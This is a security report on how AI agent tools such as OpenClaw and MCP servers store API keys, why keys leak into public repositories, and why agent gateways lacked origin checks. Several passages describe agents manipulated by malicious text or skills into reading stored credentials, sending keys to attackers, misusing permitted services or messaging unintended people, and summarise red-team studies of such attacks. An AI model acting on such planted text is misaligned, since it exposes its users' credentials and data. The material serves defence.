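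Auth0 argues that encrypting the file wouldn't solve this, because every skill would still get the same access once OpenClaw had unlocked it. A calendar skill doesn't need a GitHub token, but OpenClaw didn't stop it from reading one. Auth0 sells products for this kind of delegation, but its argument holds whichever product a user picks.

ClawHub now scans packages and can mark a release as malicious. OpenClaw's security roadmap shows the installer blocking such a release. Users can still install add-ons from elsewhere, and these checks may not cover those add-ons.

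### Which attacker each storage method stops

Three attackers matter most here. The first is another person with an ordinary account on the same computer. The second is malware running under the user's own account, including a skill that runs hostile code. The third is the user's own agent, after malicious text has misled it into looking for keys.

| Method | Another user | Malware under the same account | Manipulated agent with a shell |
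|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Stops | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop |
| Environment variable | Usually stops | Doesn't stop | Doesn't stop |
| Operating system's keychain | Stops | Stops simple file theft, sometimes more | May stop, depending on the system |
| Secrets vault | Stops | Doesn't stop if it can use the vault's login | Doesn't stop if it can use the vault's login |
| Broker that the agent can't read | Stops | Prevents copying only if the broker is out of its reach | Prevents copying, but not misuse of permitted services |
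| Hardware-bound credential | Stops | Prevents copying and makes misuse harder | Prevents copying and limits misuse |

**File permissions.** OpenClaw recommends mode 600 for its configuration file and 700 for the directory, so that only the owner can use them on Linux and macOS. The command `openclaw doctor` can check these settings and offer to correct them. These permissions don't protect the file from malware or the agent, since both normally run under the owner's account. A copy on a backup drive may have weaker permissions than the original. Full-disk encryption protects the file if someone steals the computer while it is switched off.

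An environment variable keeps an API key out of OpenClaw's configuration file and its backups, but the value often comes from another plain text file. Many developers set their keys in a shell startup file, and the shell then passes them to every program they start from it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains that the commands an agent runs inherit the variable even if the agent never reads it. Magpie avoids this by starting the agent with a clean environment.

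Windows, macOS and most Linux desktops can encrypt secrets in a keychain that unlocks when the user logs in. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends this for OpenClaw's credentials. If an infostealer copies the encrypted file to another computer, the file is normally useless there. On Windows and Linux, though, malware running under the same account can often get the system to decrypt the secret. macOS can restrict a secret to particular applications and prompt the user for approval when others try to read it.

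Developers also have to connect their software to the keychain safely. GitLab describes an OpenClaw function that saved refreshed Claude login tokens to the macOS keychain by putting them in a shell command. A specially written token could have made the shell run other commands. The fix passes the token to the keychain program without using a shell.

**Secrets vaults** such as 1Password, Bitwarden Secrets Manager and HashiCorp Vault release a key to a program that logs in. The user can change the key in one place, and no copy needs to stay in OpenClaw's files. But the program needs a credential to log in, which in OpenClaw's Bitwarden example is an access token in the gateway's environment. Malware that copies this token can fetch the same keys from the vault, so the user should limit the token's access to the few keys OpenClaw needs.

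### A broker that adds the key on the way out

A broker makes requests on the agent's behalf and adds the key itself, so the agent can use a service without holding the key. OpenClaw now includes such a broker, described in its *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, but it is off by default.

Suppose the user wants the agent's commands to be able to call OpenAI's model service:

1. The user saves the key in OpenClaw's store as a protected secret and allows it for one host, `api.openai.com`.
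2. When the agent runs a command, OpenClaw gives the command an encrypted placeholder where the key would normally be.
3. The command sends its request, with the placeholder, through a proxy on loopback. The command trusts a certificate that OpenClaw generated, so the proxy can read and change the encrypted request.
4. The proxy checks the destination. If the host is on the key's list, it replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

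If malicious text causes the agent to try to send the key to `attacker.example`, the proxy blocks the request. If the agent bypasses the proxy and sends the placeholder directly, the attacker gets a string that no service accepts. This is much better than instructing the model to keep the key secret, because it works even if the model follows the malicious text.

The agent can still misuse the permitted service, for instance by running up a bill. A service that repeats request headers in its replies could also return the real key to the agent, as OpenClaw's *Secrets* acknowledges.

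The broker's location causes a more serious problem, because the commands that can use the broker are also the ones most likely to be able to open the credential store. The broker automatically covers only commands that run directly on the gateway's computer, while commands in OpenClaw's sandbox get neither the placeholder nor the proxy settings. The store is a database file protected by file permissions, and OpenClaw says it relies on the sandbox to restrict the agent's file access. Running the broker under a separate account or on another computer would fix the problem.

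### Hardware-bound keys: the Agent Authenticator

The methods described so far all rely on an ordinary API key, which works for anyone who has it. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a replacement based on passkeys, a login method in which a phone or computer proves that it holds a private key without revealing it. A passkey needs a person's fingerprint or other gesture each time, so an agent can't use one alone. Ganesan adapts the method for software that runs unattended.

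A separate program, the authenticator, creates a different private key for each agent and service in secure hardware, such as a laptop's TPM chip or Apple's Secure Enclave. The keys cannot leave that hardware. The user then uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, a document that lists which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, which actions need fresh approval and when permission ends.

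When the agent needs to push code, for example, the service sends a random challenge. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the challenge together with the requested action and the service's origin. The program that runs the agent takes the origin from the live connection, much as a browser fills in the Origin header, so the model can't set it. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived access token tied to the hardware key, so a thief who copied the token couldn't use it on another computer.

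For a risky action, such as publishing a software package, the authenticator sends a summary to the user's phone for approval. The approval covers only that action, so an attacker can't reuse it.

Malware running under the user's account can't copy the private key, but it could request a signature from the authenticator. The authenticator therefore has to run outside the agent's account or sandbox and sign only for processes it started. Ganesan concedes that this process check is done in software, that most desktop systems can't reliably prove which process made a request, and that malware with administrator rights defeats the check. A manipulated agent can still do anything the mandate allows without approval, so secure hardware won't help much if the mandate lets the agent change every repository.

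Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents involving agents' or developers' credentials and contained the other two. These are predictions, because nobody has built a full version. Services would also have to accept the new signatures. For those that don't, the authenticator would fetch ordinary tokens through a broker, so the key for a model service that accepts only static API keys would be protected about as well as it would be with a broker alone.

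Frequent approval requests could also undermine the design, because people who see dozens a day may stop reading them. Ganesan says user studies are needed. The proposal seems most useful for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing software.

### OpenClaw's secrets commands

Version OpenClaw 2026.2.26, the release after the ClawJacked fix, introduced four commands for moving keys out of plain text.

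| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `openclaw secrets audit` | Looks for plain text keys and broken references |
| `openclaw secrets configure` | Helps the user choose a source for each key |
| `openclaw secrets apply` | Makes the planned changes and removes matching plain text keys |
| `openclaw secrets reload` | Loads the current values into the running gateway |

After the change, the configuration file contains a reference where the key used to be:

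```
apiKey: { source: "env", provider: "default", id: "OPENAI_API_KEY" }
```

With this reference, OpenClaw reads the key from an environment variable. A reference can also point to a file or to an outside program, which is how OpenClaw connects to vaults. A user who picks a plain text file moves the key from one readable file to another, although OpenClaw does check the new file's owner and permissions.

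OpenClaw's *Secrets Management* (2026), published with the new commands, told users: "Plaintext still works. Secret refs are optional." The March setup documentation still gave plain text as the default. Keeping plain text avoided breaking existing installations, but it left the unsafe option in place for users who accepted the defaults, and those users are probably the least likely to run an audit. In late November, OpenClaw's *Secrets management* still described references as an addition to plain text storage.

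The backup problem is only partly fixed. OpenClaw's *Secrets operations and behavior* says the migration deliberately makes no backups containing old plain text keys. But its list of places the audit checks doesn't include backups from earlier versions, so a user could get a clean result while one of those backups still contained a deleted key. OpenClaw's May documentation tells users to treat backups and copied configuration files as live secrets until they delete them or move them out of the agent's reach.

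References also don't cover login tokens that OpenClaw renews itself, because it must save each new value. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the agent's model logins had moved from `auth-profiles.json` to a SQLite database by September. SQLite keeps a whole database in one file and doesn't encrypt it by default. An infostealer that copied the directory would also get the database, and would need only a little more work to read it.

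OpenClaw also began using placeholders instead of real keys in its own requests to model services, so its logs and error messages show the placeholder even if something goes wrong before the request is sent. OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model* warns that this is not process isolation, because the real key is still in the same program's memory. The feature covers only keys that the user has moved to references.

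### Does malware make local encryption pointless?

OpenClaw tells users to treat disk access as the trust boundary. Defenders of plain text storage often argue from this that encrypting the keys achieves little, because malware running under the user's account can do whatever the user can. Malware could request a key from the keychain, read it from memory or record it as the user types. It could even tell the agent to make the request.

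Encryption would add little protection against an attacker who makes an effort. Hudson Rock expects infostealers to gain components that decrypt and read agents' files, as they already have for Chrome and Telegram. Encryption would add even less if OpenClaw kept the decryption key in the same directory, because malware that copied the directory would get both the files and the key.

But the malware in Hudson Rock's case made no such effort. It copied files by type and location, so a file encrypted with a key from the system's keychain would probably have been useless to whoever received it. Criminals can adapt, but each extra step takes more work and gives security software another chance to detect the theft.

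The defence also assumes that a thief must be on the computer. OX Security lists backups, disk images, synchronised folders and IT support staff among the ways someone else could get the files. A manipulated agent, which isn't malware, may have permission to read files but no access to the gateway's memory. In that case, moving the key out of those files stops the agent from reading it.

So the argument is a good reason not to rely on encryption alone, but it doesn't justify keeping keys in plain text. It also applies much less to keys stored off the computer. Malware can misuse a remote broker or a hardware key while the malware is running, but the owner can end that access by cleaning the computer and revoking its permission, without worrying that the key was copied.

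### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Any storage method can fail, so users should also limit what a thief could do with a stolen credential. Auth0 recommends tokens with narrow scopes, read-only where possible. For example, an agent that summarises one code repository needs only read access to that repository.

Short-lived tokens help because, if an infostealer takes them, they may expire before anyone buys them. Many model services issue keys that work until the owner revokes them, so the owner has to limit their lifetime by regularly revoking and replacing them.

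A spending limit caps how much a thief can spend with a stolen API key. If a service enforces a limit of $20 a day and the owner replaces the key every 30 days, the thief can spend at most $600 before the key stops working. An alert at a lower amount could reveal the theft sooner. But the limit doesn't protect private data. A thief with a token for an email account could read years of messages without spending anything.

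Replacing a key safely takes several steps:

1. Create a new key at the service, with its own limit and the narrowest useful scope.
2. Save it in the vault or store that OpenClaw uses, then run `openclaw secrets reload`.
3. Check that the agent works with the new key.
4. Revoke the old key at the service and confirm that it no longer works.

After a theft, the owner should revoke the old key first, even though this will stop the agent for a while. If an infostealer caused the theft, the owner also has to replace the gateway token, the device's keys and the logins for chat accounts, using a clean computer so that the malware can't collect the new ones.

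The last check in the list matters because an old secret can still work after a reload. GitLab's advisory of 2 July 2026 describes such a flaw in how OpenClaw handled incoming messages from Slack and Zalo, a Vietnamese chat app. OpenClaw checks a shared secret to confirm where these messages come from, and it could keep accepting the old secret after the user had changed it and run the reload command.

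## API keys in MCP configuration files and public repositories

Many developers expose their API keys by pasting them into a project's configuration file and then uploading the project to a public code-hosting site. Anyone can copy a key from there, whereas an infostealer has to get onto a computer before it can copy OpenClaw's credential files. In 2025, the security company GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of which still worked when it found them.

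### From a configuration file to GitHub

An MCP client needs to know how to start each server and which credentials to give it. Developers usually write this in a JSON file. This invented example sets up a server that searches a recipe service:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "recipe-search": {
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["recipe-server.js"],
      "env": { "RECIPE_API_KEY": "example-key-12345" }
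    }
  }
}
```

The client starts the server and passes it the key as an environment variable. If the developer saves the file as `.mcp.json` in the project's main folder, the key can become public in three ordinary steps:

1. The developer replaces the example key with a real one, and the server works.
2. They save the project in Git, a program that records its history, perhaps with one command that adds every file. Git stores a snapshot called a commit, which includes the key.
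3. They push the commit to GitHub. If the repository is public, anyone can now read the key.

In a private repository, only collaborators can read it, until the owner decides to make the project public.

Anthropic's documentation tells developers to check `.mcp.json` into version control so that the whole team gets the same tools, and VS Code's documentation gives the same advice about `.vscode/mcp.json`. Committing these files is safe as long as they contain no secrets.

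People have published their agents' working folders too. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports more than 180 secrets in public folders from OpenClaw. One was a token that gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation.

### Keys in official setup guides

Official guides have shown users how to write keys directly into these files. According to GitGuardian, some quickstart instructions for popular MCP servers put the key in the server's command or in the `env` part of the file, as in the recipe example. Examples for Postgres servers contained a full connection string, which includes the database's username and password.

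The pattern goes back to MCP's first months. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which users often set in a configuration file. Skverer's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025), a study for the security company Astrix, reports that the official examples were corrected only after thousands of developers had followed them.

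Some instructions still show a key typed into a command. Anthropic's documentation has used `AIRTABLE_API_KEY=YOUR_KEY` in an example for adding a server to Claude Code. By default, that command saves the key in the user's home directory, outside the project, so it would not normally reach GitHub unless the user chose to share the server with the project.

VS Code's page has instructions to put the configuration file in source control and, a few lines later, not to write API keys into it. Someone who follows only the first instruction will publish their key if the repository is public.

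Templates can also mislead people. The server directory mcp.so offered a sample configuration with a space for a GitHub token. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), some server owners misunderstood the sample and published their own tokens, even though their servers were unrelated to GitHub's. The researchers found nine tokens in 5,659 configurations, so this mistake was rare.

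### GitGuardian's survey of public GitHub

GitGuardian scans new public commits for secrets, including API keys, passwords and private keys. It sells tools for finding them, so it benefits when it finds many, but its survey covers far more code than the other studies here.

| Measure | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public commits | 1.94 billion | Up 43% |
| New secrets | 28.65 million | Up 34% |
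| Secrets for AI services | 1,275,105 | Up 81% |
| Secrets in MCP configuration files | 24,008 | Not given |

The number of commits grew faster than the number of leaked secrets, so the average commit was slightly less likely to contain one than in 2024. Leaked secrets for AI services grew much faster than either. GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during the year, which may explain part of that rise, although it also reprocessed its older data.

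MCP configuration files contained fewer than one in 1,000 of the new secrets, but MCP was only introduced in November 2024.

GitGuardian verified that 2,117 of the 24,008 secrets (8.8%) worked when it detected them. It doesn't describe how it tested these secrets, but in a separate scan of private code servers that had been left open, it tried credentials on the services they belonged to where possible. Such a test can be harmless. For example, Willison (2026) describes how Truffle Security tested Google keys found on public web pages by requesting a list of Gemini models from Google's service. The request succeeded with 2,863 keys.

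The 8.8% is best read as a minimum. Some of the other 91% of the MCP secrets had probably been revoked, but others may still have worked. A tester can't check a password for a database behind a firewall, and many smaller services have no automatic test.

Google API keys made up 19% of the working secrets and Postgres connection strings 14%, according to GitGuardian. Keys for Firecrawl, Perplexity and Brave Search, which agents use to search or read the web, came next. A stolen search key mostly costs its owner money, while a stolen connection string may let a stranger read or change a company's data.

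### Static keys and OAuth

Skverer's study examined which credentials MCP servers request. The researchers collected 5,205 open-source repositories and had a language model read each one's README, the file that explains how to use the software.

| Finding | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| Need credentials | 88% |
| Use static API keys or personal access tokens | 53% |
| Use OAuth | 8.5% |
| Need credentials of a type the model couldn't identify | 26.4% |

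A personal access token is a key that a user creates for their own account, often without an expiry date. Servers with static credentials outnumbered those with OAuth by about six to one. The exact shares are less certain, because the model failed to classify over a quarter of the servers and Skverer suspects it misclassified some of the others. About 30% of the repositories also did not contain real servers.

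OAuth lets a user give a program access to an account without handing over a password or a permanent key. The user adds the server's address to the client, signs in on the service's own page and approves a list of permissions. The service gives the client an access token limited to those permissions. The token normally expires after a short time, and the client can get a new one without asking the user to sign in again. The user can revoke the client's access without changing any other program's credentials. The configuration file needs only the server's address, so publishing it doesn't expose a credential.

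The tokens still have to be stored somewhere, and Ganesan notes that by default a thief can use a copy. Removing a server from Claude Code deletes the local tokens but doesn't revoke them at the service. To revoke them, users have to run `claude mcp logout` before removing the server, and the service has to support revocation.

The MCP specification adopted OAuth in March 2025 for servers that clients reach over HTTP. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 such servers online. About 30% used OAuth, 29% used static keys or tokens, and 41% required no authentication. The 30% doesn't show that OAuth's share has risen from Skverer's 8.5%, because Zhou and colleagues measured how clients log in to online servers, while Skverer's figures come from the instructions for open-source software and mostly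 concern the credentials a server needs for another service.

Developers can also get OAuth wrong. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 servers using it that they could test fully. Many services don't offer OAuth, so developers will still have to handle some static keys.

### Keeping a key out of the repository

Standard practice is to use several controls in order, so that a later one can catch what an earlier one missed.

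**References.** The shared file can hold a reference instead of the key, as OpenClaw's configuration can. In the recipe example, the developer would change one line:

```json
"env": { "RECIPE_API_KEY": "${RECIPE_API_KEY}" }
```

Claude Code replaces the reference with the value of an environment variable on each developer's computer. It also allows a default value after the variable's name, but a key written there would be published with the file. VS Code can instead ask the user for the key. Clients don't all support the same method. In *Secure secret handing for MCPs*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user who had tried VS Code's setting in Cursor learned that Cursor silently ignores it.

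**Ignored files.** The actual key is often stored in a file called `.env`. Developers can keep this file out of Git commits by listing it in `.gitignore`. They need to do this before first committing the file, because Git keeps tracking files it has already recorded. GitGuardian recommends ignoring MCP configuration files as well, which conflicts with the advice from Anthropic and VS Code to share them. A team can safely share a configuration file that contains only references to keys, but should ignore one that contains the keys themselves.

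Git can run a program called a pre-commit hook before it records each commit. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* recommends using one with a scanner such as gitleaks or git-secrets. If the scanner recognises a key, it stops the commit while the key is still only on the developer's computer. Each member of the team has to install the hook, and anyone can skip it.

With push protection, GitHub also scans commits as they arrive and can reject those that contain secrets. *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (GitHub, February 2024) announced that this would be on by default for pushes to public repositories. Developers can override the block, for example if the scanner has mistaken a harmless string for a key.

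GitHub's default push protection doesn't cover private repositories. GitHub's *What is push protection?* says owners have to turn it on for those through a separate product, GitHub Secret Protection. A key can therefore enter a private repository without being blocked and become public later with the rest of the project. GitGuardian's *GitHub push protection* (2024) notes that the feature also recognises only certain types of secret and doesn't search a repository's history. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025, and blames the delay before protection covers new providers.

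If a key still ends up in a public repository, its owner should revoke it immediately, before cleaning up the repository. GitHub reports some leaked secrets directly to the companies that issued them, according to its *Supported secret scanning patterns*, but owners shouldn't rely on the issuer to act first.

### Why deleting the file is not enough

Git keeps every earlier version of a project. When a developer deletes `.mcp.json` and commits the change, Git adds a new snapshot without the file and leaves the old one as it was. Anyone with a copy of the repository can list the commits that touched the file and open an earlier version:

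```
git log --oneline -- .mcp.json
    c4d5e6f  Delete MCP configuration
    a1b2c3d  Add recipe search

git show a1b2c3d:.mcp.json
```

The last command prints the whole file as it was in the first commit, including the key. Replacing the key with a reference doesn't remove it either, because the old version is still in the commit history.

Developers can rewrite a repository's history with git-filter-repo, but GitHub warns that the old commit may survive in clones, forks (copies under other users' accounts), pull requests and GitHub's own cached pages. A colleague with an old copy can also push the key back by accident. GitHub's support staff will remove cached pages and references in pull requests only if replacing the credential wouldn't solve the problem.

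Revoking an exposed API key usually solves the problem. The key stays visible in the repository's history but no longer works, so rewriting the history may not be worth the trouble.

Many owners never take this step. GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked when it found them in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Companies often copy one credential into many systems, and replacing it can break any of them.

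### How quickly strangers use a leaked key

Owners have only a few minutes to react after a key becomes public, judging by a June 2026 test. Codatus put working keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in 75 private repositories, made each repository public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours, and recorded every use of the keys (*Who's watching private repos turn public?*, 2026).

Someone first used one of the keys after six minutes. The test's author, who posts as peternovakdev, said in an online discussion that most keys were first used after about eight minutes. Making the repositories private again didn't help, since one visitor kept checking the copied keys for another day. When a reader called the article an advertisement, the author acknowledged that Codatus was developing a product that monitors such changes.

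Exposed keys can be tried even faster elsewhere. In May 2026, CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* reported on AWS keys planted on a decoy AI server. Most of the keys that visitors took were tested less than 90 seconds later. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a similar experiment with AWS keys that gave access to AI models, in which the first attempts to use the keys came within minutes.

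These experiments used AWS keys, so they are only indirect evidence for keys to services such as OpenAI's, which criminals may look for more or less quickly. Many of the early uses in Codatus' test were only checks that the key worked, and the expensive abuse may come later.

Stolen AI keys can be expensive. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key. KPMG cites a March 2026 article in The Register about a developer who got an $82,000 bill after a Gemini key was stolen. Neither account says the key came from GitHub.

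### Do commits made with coding agents leak more?

GitGuardian reports that commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2% in 2025, about twice the 1.5% rate for all public commits. It identified the Claude Code commits by a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. Developers can remove this line, so some were probably counted as human work.

GitGuardian excluded repositories with extreme leak rates from the comparison, but it reports no adjustment for commit size, project type or developer experience. Commit size could explain much of the difference. From April, commits made with Claude Code were about twice as long as other commits on average, so a similar number of leaks per line would have produced roughly twice as many per commit. Beginners and people building AI apps may also use Claude Code more often, and their projects may contain more keys to leak.

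The yearly figure is hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly ones. The monthly rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%, and a yearly average can't exceed the highest month. GitGuardian may have counted the two differently, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

By December, the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for commits by people alone. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. That may be part of the reason, but the rate had begun to fall before then. Claude Code commits also grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so its users at the end of the year were probably a very different group from those at the start.

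## Why the controls were missing: the cases compared

These controls were missing for several reasons. In most of the unchecked local servers, the cause was trust in loopback connections, but this had nothing to do with the open databases. Most of the cases involved defaults chosen for easy setup, and tests rarely caught the gaps because the software worked for its intended users. AI coding tools probably make such gaps more common, but developers left out the same checks before coding agents existed.

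| Case | Missing control | Mistaken assumption | Who found or analysed it | Time to fix | Documented abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's editor extensions | Origin check and token | Only the terminal program will connect | Datadog analysed it | Fixed 10 days before the advisory | None reported |
| MCP Inspector | Origin check and token | Only Inspector's own page will send commands | Tenable, and Oligo separately | About 11 weeks | None reported |
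| Cline Kanban | Origin check and token | Only the board's own page will connect | Oasis Security | Fixed within two weeks of publication | None as of June 2026 |
| OpenClaw, token theft | Origin check, and confirmation of a new gateway address | Links to the control page are safe to follow | depthfirst, and another person separately | Quick, but no number of days given | None reported |
| OpenClaw, password guessing | Origin check and guessing limit for some clients | Local connections come from the user | Oasis Security | Under 24 hours | None as of March 2026 |
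| AutoGen Studio | Login on one WebSocket | The code behind the socket will check the login | Microsoft | Fixed three months before publication | None reported |
| Moltbook | Row-level security | Callers will request only what the page requests | Wiz, and Jamieson O'Reilly separately | About three hours | No malicious edits reported |
| Lovable sites | Correct database rules | Site owners will protect their own data | Palmer and Low | A month to a first, limited scan | None reported beyond researchers' tests |
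| OpenClaw's credential files | Encrypted key storage | Only the user can read the files | OX Security | About a month to an optional fix | Malware copied one user's files |
| MCP configuration files | Keys kept out of shared files | The file will stay private | GitGuardian and others | No single fix | None traced to these files |

Few of the developers explained their reasoning, so most of the assumptions in the table are inferences from how each tool worked.

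The lack of reported abuse is weak evidence that nobody attacked these tools. Cline's server did not log where its connections came from, and an owner whose key is copied still has it and may not notice the theft. In three cases, two parties independently found the same flaw, so an attacker who looked could probably have found it too.

### Trust in loopback

Claude Code's extensions, Cline's board, OpenClaw's gateway and AutoGen Studio all relied on loopback, even though web pages can reach it through the browser. In some of these cases the missing check may have been an oversight. OpenClaw's developers, however, deliberately exempted local connections from pairing approval and from limits on password guesses.

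The developers of Nanobot, another open-source assistant, even used loopback as a fix. According to GCVE's *Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets*, the program that connects Nanobot to WhatsApp originally accepted connections on every network address. The first patch moved it to 127.0.0.1 and added a token that was off by default. The program still did not check the Origin header, so any website the user visited could connect to it, read incoming messages and send messages as the user. Version 0.1.5 fixed this.

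OpenClaw also had a loopback exception in its connection to Twilio, a service for phone calls and text messages. Twilio signs its messages so that the receiver can check where they came from, and OpenClaw had an option to skip that check. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* notes that the developers had documented the option and called it "less secure", so they knew about the risk but seem to have underestimated it.

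This cause does not explain Moltbook, the Lovable sites or keys in public repositories. OpenClaw's plain text keys reflect a similar belief, that attackers cannot reach files on the user's own disk.

### Standards and libraries that leave the check to the developer

The WebSocket standard recommends an origin check but doesn't require one. The official MCP libraries included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default, and Postgres leaves row-level security off until a developer enables it. In each case, developers had to add the protection or turn it on themselves.

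In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked each of the two coding agents to build the same web application three times on each of two frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for such software. The researchers then ran 25 tests of whether the code met the stated requirements, for example by refusing requests without a login token.

| Framework | Claude Code, average | Codex, average | Range of single runs |
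|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 96% | 92% | 92% to 96% |
| Next.js | 73% | 75% | 56% to 92% |

About half the gap between the frameworks came from six tests that FastAPI's built-in components handle automatically. On Next.js, for instance, the agents had to write their own CORS rules and sometimes got them wrong. Twelve sessions are too few for precise percentages, but the framework clearly mattered more than the agent.

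A written requirement is less effective than a built-in check. The MCP libraries left their protection off even after the specification required servers to check the Origin header. A built-in check can also fail if developers override it. Nginx UI, a control panel for the Nginx web server, used a WebSocket library that lets developers replace its origin check with their own function. According to GCVE's record, Nginx UI's developers wrote one that approved every origin.

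This cause fits OpenClaw's password flaw and AutoGen Studio less well, because both projects had written their own checks and then exempted some connections from them.

### Defaults chosen for easy setup

By default, Cline let its agent run commands without asking, OpenClaw saved keys as plain text, and Supabase gave anonymous visitors access to new tables. Each default saved the user a step but left the people least likely to change it unprotected.

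But a default setting can explain a missing control only if the tool had that control. Before their fixes, Claude Code's extensions and MCP Inspector had no token for users to turn on. In AutoGen Studio, turning on the login did not protect the WebSocket.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues compared four open-source assistants in May 2026, each the most popular project of its type. They tried 16 attacks on each, using recommended default settings wherever possible. The attacker could either send the agent messages through a chat service or supply a malicious skill.

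Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to a clean state before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the attack reached its goal, such as reading a stored credential, so the result did not depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
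|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | A rewrite with security as its main aim | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | A deliberately small program | 7 | 8 | 1 |

NemoClaw runs OpenClaw without changing its code, but five attacks that worked on OpenClaw, including the theft of stored credentials, failed on NemoClaw. This result is the most useful here because it shows that a stricter environment can protect a user's keys even when the agent stays the same.

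Pirch and colleagues credit IronClaw's lower total to its focus on security and its smaller set of features. This explanation is only partly convincing, since four attacks did not apply to IronClaw and seven of the other twelve worked. Seven attacks also worked against Nanobot, but the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which is off by default, so a user who kept the default settings might have been less safe.

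All four agents let one user read another user's data and could be made to message people they should not have contacted. The study left out attacks on web control panels, so it doesn't show which agents check the Origin header.

### Prototypes used as products

AutoGen Studio's developers called it a research prototype, and OpenClaw's creator called it a hobby, which helps explain why nobody had finished the security work.

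They probably reached few of the people at risk. OX Security counted more than 350,000 downloads of OpenClaw from npm, a site for sharing JavaScript packages, within days of the tool becoming popular. Some MCP developers ran Inspector without choosing to, because another command started it.

Calling a tool a prototype may excuse a missing check, but finished products have lacked the check too. Claude Code was already a commercial product when Anthropic fixed the flaw in its extensions. IBM's Db2 Mirror, which keeps copies of company databases in sync, also had a cross-site WebSocket hijacking flaw in 2025.

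### Fast growth and few maintainers

OpenClaw is the main evidence for this cause. OX Security counted over 300 contributors, many of them adding code daily, as the project's popularity grew rapidly. But depthfirst found the token flaw in every version up to 2026.1.24-1, so the flaw probably predates most of the users. Moltbook's tables were open within three days of its launch.

Growth explains the difficult repairs better than it explains the original mistakes. OpenClaw's maintainers needed three releases to extend their origin checks, while new reports kept coming in. A staff shortage is unlikely to explain the flaws at Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenClaw's volunteers fixed the password flaw within a day, while Anthropic took about eleven weeks to fix Inspector.

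### The 470 OpenClaw advisories

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, by three researchers at Texas A&M University, examines 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. It describes three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the next twelve days, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first group, and 247 more arrived by mid-April.

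| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway's WebSocket interface | 121 | 26% |
| Incoming chat messages | 119 | 25% |
| Rules for which commands may run | 77 | 16% |
| Passing the agent's requests to its tools | 69 | 15% |
| The sandbox | 39 | 8% |
| Everything else | 45 | 10% |

Of the 121 advisories about the gateway's WebSocket interface, 7 were critical and 47 were high severity, more than for any other part. The advisories cover many kinds of error, including leaked tokens and missing permission checks, so the total does not show how many origin checks were missing.

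The researchers' main finding is that OpenClaw enforced trust separately at each call site (each place where one part of the program calls another), with no shared layer to apply the same rules everywhere. Developers who added a connection or command had to decide again whom to trust, and they could forget the check or get it wrong.

For example, OpenClaw has separate code for 15 chat services. The user lists the people who may give the agent instructions, and the code for each service checks every sender against that list. The code for Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, accepted either a permanent account ID or a changeable display name. If the list contained "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and instruct the agent.

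Thirteen advisories in the February part of the collection record this mistake on different services. The researchers argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented the mistake in all thirteen cases.

Separate checks also made it easier for attackers to combine flaws. The code that sent the gateway token relied on its caller to supply a safe address. The code that handled commands let anyone with sufficient access change the rules for approving commands. Each decision could seem reasonable on its own, but no check covered the whole sequence from a misdirected token to a command running on the user's computer.

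AutoGen Studio fits this explanation well, because its developers left the login check to separate functions, and one of them omitted it. Cline's board fits less well, since none of its three WebSocket endpoints had authentication. Moltbook does not fit, because Postgres already provided a shared layer of rules, but nobody had turned it on.

The researchers worked backwards from patches and did not compare OpenClaw with a similar project that has one shared layer. Their explanation is persuasive for the repeated chat errors, but the study can't show how many of the 470 advisories a better design would have prevented.

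### Tests that cover only permitted use

One of OpenClaw's tests required unsafe behaviour. Each Telegram account has a permanent number and may also have a username, which its owner can give up and someone else can then claim. OpenClaw accepted either as proof of identity, and the test confirmed that a message from a listed username got through.

The original test checked that the feature worked, but not whether a stranger could use it. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test's expected result, so it now passes only if OpenClaw blocks the message.

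Other developers could easily have missed their gaps in the same way. AutoGen Studio's login page would have worked when a developer tested it, the owner of a Lovable site sees the right data whether or not the database is open, and Cline's board worked normally for its users.

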